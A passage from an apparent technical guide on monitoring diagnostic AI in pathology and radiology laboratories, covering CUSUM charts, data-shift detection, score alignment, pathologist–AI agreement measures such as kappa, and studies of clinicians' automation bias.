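For output monitoring, y is 1 if the software flags the case and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of a flag, p, comes from similar cases in the reference period, such as those from the same clinic with the same specimen type. R is the odds multiplier that the chart should detect. If R is 2, a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) rises to 46% (odds of 6 to 7).

With p = 0.30 and R = 2, a flagged slide adds 0.693 − 0.262 = 0.431 to the sum and an unflagged one subtracts 0.262. If nothing has changed, 30% of slides are flagged and the sum tends to fall by 0.054 a slide, so it stays near zero. If the odds have doubled, it rises by about 0.058 a slide and would take roughly 80 slides to reach a limit of 4.5. The true average is nearer 70, because the sum can't go below zero, which limits how much a run of unflagged slides can lower it.

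The less expected a result is, the larger its weight. At a clinic where the software normally flags 80% of biopsies, a flag adds 0.105 to the sum and an unflagged biopsy subtracts 0.588. If that clinic sends more patients, the laboratory's overall flagged share rises, but the sum does not tend to rise. The laboratory must estimate p, the expected probability of a flag, without using the model's own score. Otherwise, a scanner that raised the scores would also raise the expected number of flags, and the chart would not detect the change.

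Steiner and colleagues illustrated the value of this adjustment with data from 6,994 operations at one British centre. Trainee surgeons' patients had a death rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted chart signalled that the trainees were performing unusually well. The trainees had easier cases, and the signal disappeared after adjustment. An unadjusted chart also wrongly signalled that an experienced surgeon was performing badly.

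A laboratory needs a second chart to detect a fall in flags, which may mean missed cancers. Steiner and colleagues used R = 0.5 for theirs. With this value and p = 0.30, an unflagged slide adds 0.163 to the chart and a flagged one subtracts 0.531.

In output monitoring, y records only a flag, so a signal may be unrelated to errors, whereas in surgery y recorded a death and a signal meant that outcomes had changed.

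### Setting the limit by simulation

No simple formula gives the exact average run length when p varies between cases, so laboratories usually choose the limit by simulation:

1. Draw a case at random from the reference set and note its p.
2. Flag it with probability p and add the corresponding weight to the sum.
3. Continue until the sum reaches a trial limit, and record how many cases this took.
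4. Repeat this several thousand times. The mean is the average run length when nothing has changed.
5. Adjust the limit until false alarms are acceptably rare, then repeat the simulation with doubled odds to see how long detection takes.

Steiner and colleagues instead calculated the run lengths directly. They divided the possible values of the sum into about 250 steps and worked out the probability of moving from each step to every other. In their data, a limit of 4.5 gave about 9,600 operations between false alarms, or around nine years, and the chart took an average of 215 operations to detect a doubling in the odds of death. At the same false-alarm rate, a chart that added up the difference between observed and expected deaths took 485 operations to detect the same change. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, also found by simulation that the risk-adjusted CUSUM performed much better than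 the variable life adjusted display, a chart widely used to monitor surgery.

The limit of 4.5 won't suit every pathology laboratory, because the frequency of false alarms depends on how many slides the laboratory scans. If every slide has a 30% chance of a flag, this limit gives a false alarm roughly every 2,000 slides, which is every other day for a laboratory that scans 1,000 slides a day. Doubling the limit to 9 increases the gap to around 200,000 slides, or 200 working days, but detecting a doubling in the odds of a flag still takes only about 145 slides, up from 70. A high limit therefore suits a busy laboratory, while 4.5 would be more reasonable for the English hospital, with 1,000 biopsies a year.

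These figures assume that slides are independent, but slides from one patient often get the same output. A laboratory should therefore either chart one result per patient or sample whole patients in the simulation. The laboratory also needs a good estimate of p. Steiner and colleagues re-estimated their risks 1,000 times from random resamples of 2,218 operations. The experienced surgeon's adjusted chart normally stayed within the limit, but the 95th percentile of the resampled charts briefly crossed it.

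### Two changed hospitals, one loss of accuracy

A study of one pathology AI model at two unfamiliar hospitals shows that a change in the images doesn't always affect the outputs. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) used Camelyon17, a public collection of small image patches from lymph nodes, each labelled as tumour or normal. Guan and Zhou pooled three hospitals that used the same scanner as the reference set and treated two others as new sites. The model, PathGen-CLIP, compares each patch with short written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue, then converts the two similarities into probabilities. Its developers had not trained it on Camelyon17, and Guan and Zhou did not adjust it.

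They drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each new hospital, each with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. They then measured how much each batch's features differed from those of the reference set, and divided this by the typical difference for batches drawn from the reference set.

| | Hospitals 1–3 (reference) | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Pannoramic | Hamamatsu | Philips |
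| Patches available | 33,560 | 34,904 | 85,054 |
| Mahalanobis shift, relative to reference batches | 1 | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUC | – | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in margin index | – | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every measure of input shift showed a large change at both hospitals. Maximum mean discrepancy, for example, was about 25 times its normal value. But the AUC fell only at hospital 4. The Mahalanobis shift was twice as large at hospital 5, so a laboratory that prioritised sites by the size of this shift would have investigated hospital 5 first.

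Guan and Zhou also released DomainSAT, a free program that runs 13 shift tests on spreadsheets of features from two sites. It plots each feature for both sites, so staff can see what has changed without writing code. It analyses stored data, so a laboratory would need other software to raise alarms as slides arrive.

### Using confidence as a warning

At hospital 4, many of PathGen-CLIP's tumour probabilities moved towards 0.5, and the values for tumour and normal patches overlapped. At hospital 5 they stayed well apart. Guan and Zhou propose two indices to detect such a loss of confidence without diagnoses. The margin index measures the average distance of the probabilities from the threshold, which they set at 0.5:

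margin index = 2 × mean |p − 0.5|

In this formula, p is the model's tumour probability for a patch. The entropy index uses a standard measure of uncertainty:

entropy index = 1 − mean H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The margin and entropy indices are both 1 when every probability is 0 or 1, and both 0 when every probability is 0.5. Four patches with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05 have a margin index of 0.85 and an entropy index of 0.62. If the probabilities move to 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40, the indices fall to 0.15 and 0.02. Both indices were lower than in the reference set in all 20 batches from hospital 4 and higher in all 20 from hospital 5.

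Guan and Zhou conclude that the indices are closely related to performance, but their 40 batches are much weaker evidence than 40 hospitals would be. The 20 batches of 5,000 from hospital 4 were drawn from only 34,904 patches, so each patch was used about three times on average. All the batches from one hospital also share its scanner and stain. The experiment therefore effectively tested the indices on two shifts, and an index that rose or fell at random would have had a one-in-four chance of moving in the right direction on both.

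The fixed balance between tumour and normal patches also made the task easier than it would be in a laboratory. Suppose a model is more confident about cancers than about benign slides, with margin indices of 0.9 and 0.4. If the malignant share fell from 76% to 55%, the highest and lowest shares among the English hospitals, the overall index would fall from 0.78 to 0.68. This is nearly twice the fall at hospital 4, even though the model would be as accurate as before on both kinds of slide.

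A model can also be wrong with high confidence. If a new stain gave most benign slides a score of 0.95, the index could rise while specificity fell sharply. Guan and Zhou judged harm only by AUC, which would not reveal that scores had shifted uniformly past the threshold. The shift at hospital 5 may therefore have been harmful at the threshold in use, despite the higher AUC.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence. If a model's average confidence in its chosen labels is 0.93, the simplest estimate is that 93% of them are correct. This is usually too optimistic, so MOVAL first corrects the confidence using cases with known labels. It makes a separate correction for each class, because models trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident about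 it and underconfident about the others. This also lets MOVAL estimate sensitivity and AUC. Li and colleagues report that it reduced the error of such estimates by 43% in real-world classification tasks. But MOVAL learns its corrections from the old images, so it would probably still overestimate accuracy if a new scanner made the model confidently wrong.

### Matching new scores to old ones

If a scanner change has moved the scores but kept their ranking, a laboratory can correct them without diagnoses. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, call their method Unsupervised Prediction Alignment:

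1. Collect the model's scores for the reference set and for recent cases from the changed scanner.
2. Work out what share of scores falls at or below each value in both groups.
3. Replace each new score with the reference score that has the same share below it, drawing straight lines between the known points.

In the earlier example of the scanner update, 36% of the new outputs are above 1.5, and 36% of the old ones were above 1. The method therefore converts an output of 1.5 into 1, and sensitivity and specificity both return to 84%.

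Most of the evidence comes from radiology. Roschewitz and colleagues trained a breast cancer model on mammograms and set its threshold so that sensitivity equalled specificity on one make of scanner. When they tested it on three other makes, the model kept its AUC, but its sensitivity and specificity were no longer balanced. Alignment largely restored the balance.

| | Youden's index before | Youden's index after |
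|---|---|---|
| Mammography, scanner B | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Mammography, scanner C | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| Mammography, scanner D | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Pathology, hospital 4 | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Pathology, hospital 5 | 0.859 | 0.863 |

Only scanner B improved much overall. For the others, alignment mainly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. A sensitivity of 97% with a specificity of 90% gives the same index as 93.5% for both, but a laboratory that doesn't read cleared cases might well prefer the higher sensitivity.

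The pathology rows come from the same two Camelyon17 hospitals that Guan and Zhou later used. Roschewitz and colleagues trained their model on patches from the three reference hospitals, and it kept its AUC at hospital 4, where PathGen-CLIP's AUC fell by about 0.25. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the model as well as the images. Alignment could not have reversed PathGen-CLIP's drop, because alignment can't change the order of the scores.

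Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a scanner software update by sharpening mammograms. With 250 new cases each week, they refitted the alignment on the previous two weeks of cases. The balance changed abruptly after the update and then recovered quickly. Some delay is inevitable because the two-week window at first still contains images from before the update. At sites with several scanners, the method aligns each one separately, so an update to one doesn't affect the others.

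In mammography, 250 cases (1,000 images) from the new scanner were enough for a good correction. The English hospital would need three months to collect that many prostate biopsies. The pathology test used 5,000 patches for alignment but didn't establish how many patients a laboratory would need.

### When more patients have cancer

Alignment assumes that the share of patients with the disease has stayed about the same. If it has risen, the method treats the extra cancers as a fault in the scores. In the example with more cancer and an unchanged scanner, the software rightly flags 50% of cases, and alignment would lower this back to 36%. Specificity would rise from 84% to 94%, but sensitivity would fall from 84% to 67%. Among 1,000 patients, 494 of them with cancer, missed cancers would double from about 80 to 160.

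Roschewitz and colleagues state this assumption clearly and advise against automatic correction if the cause of the change is unknown. The assumption is fairly safe in breast screening, where about 2% of the images were positive and the rate is usually similar between sites with similar populations. It is much less safe for prostate biopsies. If the laboratory knows the new share of positive cases, it can resample the reference set to match.

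Because the glass slides still exist, a laboratory can scan the same set on the old and new scanners and align the two sets of scores. Both sets come from the same patients, so a change in prevalence can't affect the result. This doesn't help with a new stain, which would require fresh sections.

Without such a set, the laboratory has to infer the cause from the images and outputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a procedure for this:

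1. Compare the new outputs with the reference outputs using Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, and the image features using maximum mean discrepancy. Continue only if at least one test detects a change.
2. Estimate the new share of each diagnosis from the model's outputs.
3. Resample the reference set to have those shares, and compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause is a prevalence shift.
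4. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed at first but now match, conclude that both the images and the prevalence have changed. Otherwise, conclude that only the images have.

The procedure was tested on chest radiographs, mammograms and photographs of the retina, but not on pathology slides. It correctly identified a prevalence shift 85% of the time on average with 500 images, and 95% with 1,000. It identified acquisition shifts 89% of the time with 500 images or, for mammography, 250 examinations. When prevalence and the images changed at the same time, it was correct 85% of the time on average with 1,000 images.

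The procedure needs tests on both model outputs and image features. Output tests were better at detecting prevalence shifts, but with 250 mammography examinations they detected only 25% of acquisition shifts. Feature tests detected at least 80%, unless the features came from a network with random weights. The shifts that output tests missed weren't necessarily harmful. The mammography model classified breast density, and if a different scanner didn't change its outputs, its accuracy may not have changed much either.

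The second step is weak because it estimates prevalence from outputs that the scanner may already have altered. In the scanner update example, the flagged share would give an estimate of 49% cancer, although the true share was still 30%. The procedure could then indicate that both the scanner and the patients had changed. It also can't distinguish an acquisition shift from a change in the type of patient, such as a higher proportion of women, because both alter the images. Records of scanners and patients' ages would help to separate the two.

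### A new threshold for NHS breast screening

A recent deployment in radiology shows how these problems arise together. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Google's mammography system at 12 London sites belonging to two NHS screening services. The system ran silently, so its results did not affect patients. The trial began in late 2023, but the researchers had set the thresholds using older images, mostly from 2016. They reviewed the results after about two weeks.

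| | AI recall rate | First human reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The recall rate is the share of women whom the reader would call back for more tests. Kelly and colleagues used it because cancer outcomes weren't available yet. They wanted the system's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, so they raised the thresholds. Service 1 met the target, but service 2 was still more than five points above.

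The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the earlier retrospective study and the silent trial, so a monitor that tracked only AUC would have missed the problem. Counting positive outputs could have revealed it quickly. The system's recall rate in the retrospective study was 6.5%, and a rise to about 12% roughly doubles the odds of recall. A CUSUM chart with a limit of 4.5 would detect this after about 200 women on average. The system had read images from 3,678 women by the time the researchers changed the thresholds.

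Kelly and colleagues could not attribute the rise to a single cause. In the retrospective data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one, so equipment probably contributed. Human readers had also become more specific since 2016, which widened the gap between them and the system. The mix of patients varied from week to week, and cancer was more common after the threshold change than before.

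That last difference matters because a fixed recall target has the same weakness as alignment. If more women have cancer, keeping the recall rate from rising means missing more cancers. The trial included only 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women, too few to measure precisely how many cancers the higher thresholds would miss.

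## Tracking agreement between pathologists and the AI

A chart of the model's outputs can show that it now flags more cases, but not whether the extra flags are correct. As long as pathologists read every case, their diagnoses provide a check on each output. Agreement is how often the recorded diagnosis matches the AI's output, and a laboratory can calculate it within days, without waiting for later biopsies or operations. Agreement can overstate the AI's accuracy, because the pathologist and the AI can make the same mistake, and a pathologist who has seen the output may have changed the diagnosis to match it.

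### What to record for each case

In one case from Articulate Pro, the study of Paige Prostate at three English hospitals, the pathologist first gave the cancer Grade Group 3, and the software then proposed Grade Group 4. After a second opinion, the signed report gave Grade Group 2. If the laboratory had stored only the AI output and the signed report, the case would look like an ordinary disagreement, and no one could tell that the output led to a review or that the review lowered the pathologist's original grade.

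A useful log therefore contains:

- the pathologist's opinion before the AI output appears, locked against later editing
- the AI output, including the score if the product supplies one
- the pathologist's opinion immediately after seeing the output
- the final diagnosis, which may also reflect extra stains and second opinions
- the reason for overriding the output
- the model version and the threshold in use.

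The reason recorded for a disagreement should be specific enough to act on. "Fold read as tumour" points to the slide preparation, while "pattern now graded differently" points to a change in the criteria. The laboratory also needs to record the model version so it can tell whether a rise in agreement began with a software update or with a change in the pathologists' behaviour. It should record which pathologist read the case too, because the average can stay the same while one pathologist agrees with the model more often and another less often.

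The pathologist's first opinion is the hardest item to collect. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) recommends recording it before the AI output appears, so that the pathologist compares the output with a conclusion already reached. Casu is the medical director of a company that sells pathology software, and presents the strategy as plausible but unproven. Recording every first opinion also takes time, as the English hospital that abandoned its second-read phase found. Hiding the output at first in a random tenth of cases takes less time. At a hospital with 1,000 prostate biopsies a year, this gives 100 independent opinions. If 90 of them match the AI, the true agreement is probably between 84% and 96%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a large change but not a small one.

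### Turning written reports into labels

Software returns a flag or a grade for each slide, but a pathologist usually writes a few sentences about each specimen, so the laboratory first has to choose a common unit and decide what counts as a match. Browning and colleagues compared whole cases, using the pathologist's highest grade and the software's highest grade. They ignored any grade that the software gave to an area the pathologist considered benign. They also didn't require a review when one grade was Grade Group 4 and the other was 5, because the difference rarely affects treatment. Counting those cases as matches would raise agreement at one hospital from 51% to about 60%. Changing such a rule partway through monitoring would therefore make agreement jump without any change in the model.

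The next step is to extract the diagnosis from the text. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a 2025 interview study, found that comparing AI results with written reports by hand was fairly common. Ten participants weren't monitoring their AI at all, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. A keyword search is faster than reading, but a search for "adenocarcinoma" also matches phrases that don't report a current diagnosis, such as "no evidence of adenocarcinoma" and "adenocarcinoma treated in 2021".

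A large language model can take the whole sentence into account when searching reports. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, a 2026 radiology study, used one to search 9,622 German reports of head scans for five kinds of abnormality. For each kind, the model answered "yes" or "no/not mentioned" and gave a short explanation. A doctor then checked 471 randomly chosen reports without seeing the model's answers. The hospital ran the model on its own computers, so no patient data left the site. A pathology laboratory could use the same procedure, but it should separate "no" from "not mentioned", because not mentioning a finding doesn't necessarily rule it out. It would also need a fixed label for uncertain diagnoses such as ASAP, and a rule for reports that the pathologist later amends.

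Even a low rate of extraction errors matters because true disagreements are often rare. Suppose the AI and the pathologist disagree in 3% of cases, and the extraction step gets 2% of reports wrong at random. The measured disagreement rate would be 4.9%, and two in five of the apparent disagreements would be extraction errors. Someone should therefore read the original report before treating a disagreement as a possible mistake by the AI.

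### Percent agreement, direction and kappa

Percent agreement is the number of matching cases divided by the total. Like accuracy, it can be high even when a model is useless. If 5% of cases are positive, software that never flags anything agrees with the pathologist 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

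Chance agreement is the rate expected if the pathologist and the AI each kept their own share of positive results but assigned them to cases at random. Software that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, which is a fairer description of its performance than 95% agreement. However, kappa also depends on prevalence. The table shows two sets of 2,000 cases, in both of which the AI has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% measured against the pathologist's diagnoses.

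| | 50% of cases positive | 5% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 950 | 95 |
| Only the pathologist positive | 50 | 5 |
| Only the AI positive | 50 | 95 |
| Both negative | 950 | 1,805 |
| Observed agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 86.5% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.63 |

In the right-hand column, the pathologist calls 5% of cases positive and the AI calls 9.5%. By chance, both would call the same case positive 0.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.095) and negative 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.905). Because chance agreement is so high, the same 5% disagreement rate lowers kappa much more.

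Neither the AI nor the pathologist has changed between the two columns. A laboratory that took on a large screening programme could see its kappa fall from 0.90 to 0.63 and start looking for a fault that doesn't exist. To avoid this, it can calculate agreement separately for cases the pathologist called positive and those the pathologist called negative. In this example, both figures stay at 95%.

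Percent agreement and kappa don't show the direction of disagreement. Suppose the AI and the pathologists disagree on 20 cases a month, ten of them cancers that the AI didn't flag and ten of them false alarms. If the split changes to 18 unflagged cancers and two false alarms, percent agreement stays the same and kappa hardly changes. The laboratory should therefore chart the two kinds of disagreement separately.

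The direction of disagreement matters for grades too. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compared the software's prostate cancer grades with those of two specialists. Of 109 malignant slides, the software gave 57 the same grade as the specialists did, 47 a higher grade and five a lower one. Some of its errors came from folds, air bubbles or inflammation that it misclassified as high-grade tumour.

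The study also gives three values of kappa for the same grades. Ordinary kappa, which treats all mismatches as equally bad, was 0.53. Linear weighting, which gives partial credit according to how close the grades are, raised it to 0.76. Quadratic weighting, which is more lenient towards near misses, raised it to 0.87, which looks excellent even though the software overgraded 43% of the cancers.

Even the lowest figure overstates agreement on the malignant slides, because it seems to include the 41 benign ones. Unweighted kappa can't be higher than the observed agreement, which was 52% for the malignant slides alone, and the published counts imply a kappa of about 0.34 for those slides. A laboratory comparing its kappa with a published value needs to use the same weighting and the same kinds of case.

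### How much agreement to expect

Pathologists often disagree with each other about Gleason grading, which limits how well any software can agree with them. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) cites kappas between pathologists of 0.30 to 0.70. Browning and colleagues cite 0.4–0.5 for general pathologists and 0.6–0.7 for specialists. The software's kappas with the English pathologists, 0.51 and 0.38, were therefore close to those between general pathologists.

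Disagreement between pathologists limits how often software can agree with them. Suppose two pathologists independently grade the same 100 cancers and agree on 70. Software can match both of them on those 70 but at most one of them on the other 30, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 85%. If a laboratory records 95% agreement once pathologists can see the output, either some of them are changing their grades to match the software or each other, or the cases have become easier.

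Variation between pathologists can also look like a change in the model. If a new pathologist grades more strictly than their colleagues, agreement may fall within a month of their arrival. Mulliqi and colleagues faced a similar problem when they planned to test a prostate AI system on slides from several countries, because each site had its own pathologists and reporting habits. They arranged for one experienced pathologist to regrade some slides from every site without seeing the AI's results. A laboratory could likewise have one expert regrade cases from before and after a fall in agreement. If the AI agrees with the expert equally well on both sets, the local pathologists' grading has probably changed.

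### FAMOS: monitoring inputs, outputs and agreement together

The most complete recent trial of agreement monitoring comes from radiology. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that tracks images, AI outputs and readers' decisions at two NHS organisations. "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. Newton's Tree, a London company whose staff took part in the study, makes the system.

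The trial was a simulation in which the researchers ran two commercial AI products on old chest radiographs, 898 at site 1 and 564 at site 2. New results reached the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image entered the system. Neither vendor updated its product during the study.

**Inputs.** A foundation model converted each radiograph into features, which the researchers compressed to 27 numbers. They used Hotelling's T-squared to measure how unusual each image was. To set the threshold, they drew 1,000 random resamples of the 898 images and, in each one, found the T-squared value that 10% of the images exceeded. The threshold was the 95th percentile of these 1,000 values, so it was slightly higher than the value that 10% of the original images exceeded.

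FAMOS flagged 78 images, or 8.7%. The method would flag about 9% of almost any collection, so this share does not measure the collection's quality. If every image became equally blurred, the threshold would shift too, and the share flagged would barely change. To detect a change over time, a hospital would have to set the threshold on a reference set and then keep it fixed.

Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, mainly poor positioning, implants or medical devices, and artefacts, but their breakdown covers only 66 of 78 images (85%). More importantly, they don't compare this with the rate among unflagged images. They had aimed to include about 400 images with visible artefacts, so problems may have been common among the unflagged images too.

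FAMOS used CUSUM charts, risk-adjusted for age and sex, to look for a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report each finding. One product gave three signals, for more cases of one kind of lung opacity than expected and fewer cases of calcification and unfolding of the aorta. The other gave one signal, for more masses in the centre of the chest. The researchers set each chart to have a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 40 charts would be expected to give two signals even if nothing had changed. They acknowledge that some of the four signals may be due to chance.

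Both results are for site 1 only, because the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the data from site 2 too late. A hospital that investigated a complaint two months after a diagnosis would have the same problem. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic archiving.

Four readers at each site reviewed 180 radiographs each, in ten sessions of 18 over three months. Two readers used each product. They saw the AI output from the start and chose "accept" or "reject". If they rejected it, they had to choose one of three reasons: incorrect input data, incorrect results or a poor-quality result. Accepting meant agreeing with every finding in the output, so a product that lists more findings will tend to have a lower acceptance rate. If a reader agreed with each of ten independent findings 95% of the time, they would accept about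 60% of outputs.

The researchers analysed these decisions with a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁ × session + u

Here β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the change per session and u is a separate adjustment for each reader. The adjustment is needed because one reader's 180 decisions are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble a colleague's.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
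|---|---|---|
| Starting level, β₀ | 0.941 | 0.832 |
| Change per session, β₁ | −0.010 | 0.074 |
| 95% confidence interval for β₁ | −0.066 to 0.046 | 0.012 to 0.137 |
| Modelled acceptance at the start | 72% | 70% |
| Modelled acceptance after ten sessions | 70% | 83% |

At site 2, the odds of acceptance rose by about 8% each session (e^0.074 = 1.077) and roughly doubled over ten sessions. The confidence interval is wide, covering final acceptance rates from 72% to 90% for the same starting level.

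Luis and colleagues also plotted a CUSUM chart for each reader. After each case, the running sum rises by 1 minus the expected acceptance rate if the reader accepted the output, and falls by the expected rate if they rejected it. With an expected rate of 0.70, an acceptance adds 0.30 and a rejection subtracts 0.70. Unlike in the CUSUM charts described earlier, this sum can go below zero, so a run of rejections in the early sessions can cancel out a later rise in acceptance.

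At site 2, one reader's sum rose towards the upper limit, another's fell, and the other two showed no sustained trend. No reader at either site crossed a limit. This is consistent with the regression, which combined 720 decisions, while each chart had only 180. A reader who followed the average trend at site 2 would finish with a sum of about 13. Chance alone gives the sum after 180 cases a standard deviation of about 6, so a limit of three standard deviations would be about 18, and the chart would usually miss a rise from 70% to 83%.

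The regression may also make the trend look more certain than it is. It allowed each reader a different starting level but assumed that all four changed at the same rate, although the charts showed two moving in opposite directions. With only four readers, a different choice of staff could have reversed the result. The readers at site 2 were senior trainees who did the reviews alongside clinical duties, while those at site 1 were experienced radiographers with dedicated sessions. Luis and colleagues suggest experience or workload might explain the difference between the sites. That is plausible, but the two groups are small and differ in several ways.

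The study had no reference diagnoses, so it can't show whether the readers at site 2 were accepting more correct outputs or more wrong ones. The paper's abstract describes the rise as "suggesting evolving automation bias", but its results section describes it more cautiously, as a reason to investigate.

### Three explanations for rising agreement

Agreement can rise because the model has improved, because pathologists have learned to trust it, or because they have stopped checking it. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of every 100 cases. At first, pathologists accept 80 of the correct outputs and two of the wrong ones, so agreement is 82%. Agreement then rises to 90%. The agreement chart would look the same whether they now accept 88 correct outputs and two wrong ones, which is justified trust, or 82 correct outputs and eight wrong ones, which is probably automation bias.

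| Explanation | Agreement with opinions recorded before the AI output | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | Rises | Unchanged |
| Justified trust | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Automation bias | Unchanged | Rises |

The data in the middle column come from *blinded reads*, in which the pathologist gives an opinion before seeing the output. If only the assisted reads have moved closer to the AI, the change is in how people use it. If the blinded reads have moved closer too, the model may have improved, but the cases may also have become easier, or pathologists may have adopted the software's way of grading. The log of model versions helps to show whether the model changed. In FAMOS, a better model couldn't explain the rise at site 2 because neither product had changed.

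*Adjudication* means asking experts to settle the correct diagnosis. They should not know which opinion came from the pathologist and which from the AI, and they should review some agreements as well as disagreements. If they review only disagreements, they never see the wrong outputs that pathologists accepted, so they find fewer errors when automation bias leads pathologists to accept more wrong outputs.

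*Known-wrong outputs* test directly whether pathologists are still checking the AI's output. The laboratory takes old slides with well-established diagnoses, attaches a wrong AI output to some, and mixes them into a review session. It shouldn't do this in live reporting, where a wrong output could affect a patient. The test needs a fairly large number of wrong outputs, so it makes sense to combine the results of several pathologists. If one pathologist accepts two of 20 wrong outputs one year and six of 20 the next, the difference could easily be due to chance.

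Automation bias also distorts any accuracy figure based on the signed diagnosis. Suppose the software flags 90 of 100 cancers and pathologists confirm all 90. If they worked independently and found nine of the ten cancers it missed, the records would contain 99 cancers and the software's measured sensitivity would be 91%. If they relied on it too much and found only five of the ten, the records would contain 95 cancers and its measured sensitivity would be 95%, so the software would seem better because the pathologists had missed more cancers.

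### Experiments on automation bias

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

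The participants made an estimate for each image without AI, then another at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a real model that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

With AI assistance, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a cut-off for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant switched to the AI's side of the cut-off. These switches corrected an error in 29 cases but introduced one in 38, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

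The 38 harmful switches are 7% of all 560 assisted estimates. Casu describes the 7% as a share of the cases in which the pathologist was initially right, but the 560 estimates also include cases in which the pathologist was initially wrong. To measure susceptibility to automation bias, we would divide by only the cases in which the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong. There must be fewer than 560 of these, so the rate would be higher than 7%. If there were 150, for example, it would be 25%.

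However, the AI may not have caused all 38 switches. People give slightly different estimates when they see the same image again, so someone who first said 24% might say 27% the second time without any help. The experiment had no group that made both estimates unaided, so it can't separate this variation from the effect of the AI.

Time pressure didn't change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 in each condition. The mean error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with time pressure and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

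There is stronger evidence that participants moved towards the AI's estimate. In a regression predicting the final estimate, the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would tend to finish at almost 30%, on the other side of the cut-off. With time pressure, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. When a number people have seen pulls their own estimate towards it, the effect is called anchoring. The weights probably overstate anchoring, because a second estimate made without the AI would also tend to move towards the AI's estimate if that was accurate. But Rosbach and colleagues also found a weaker pull towards inaccurate AI estimates, which is harder to explain without anchoring.

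On a scale of reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), participants with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a pathologist's confidence in an assisted diagnosis isn't good evidence of independent judgement.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, studied a diagnosis with more serious consequences. Eight pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies twice, once with an AI tool and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. They classified the slides as normal tissue, one of two grades of precancerous change, or invasive cancer.

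With the AI, agreement between the pathologists rose from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.74, and their sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 83% to 89%. They missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of invasive cancers, instead of about 54. But the AI was also wrong in 19 of those 35. These 19 readings came from only six slides, and in five of the readings the same pathologist had diagnosed the cancer correctly without the AI. As in the tumour-cell experiment, some of these reversals might have happened on a second reading anyway.

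The AI had marked all six of its predictions as low confidence. Two of the less experienced pathologists still followed predictions that were badly wrong. Two specialists either chose a more serious diagnosis than the AI or accepted a prediction that was less wrong. There were too few people to establish an effect of experience, but these cases show that displaying a confidence score doesn't ensure that pathologists use it. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning for such cases.

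The overall result still favours using the AI, since it prevented more missed cancers than it seems to have caused. But agreement between pathologists rose even while the AI was leading some of them to miss cancers, so a laboratory that tracked only agreement would have recorded an improvement.

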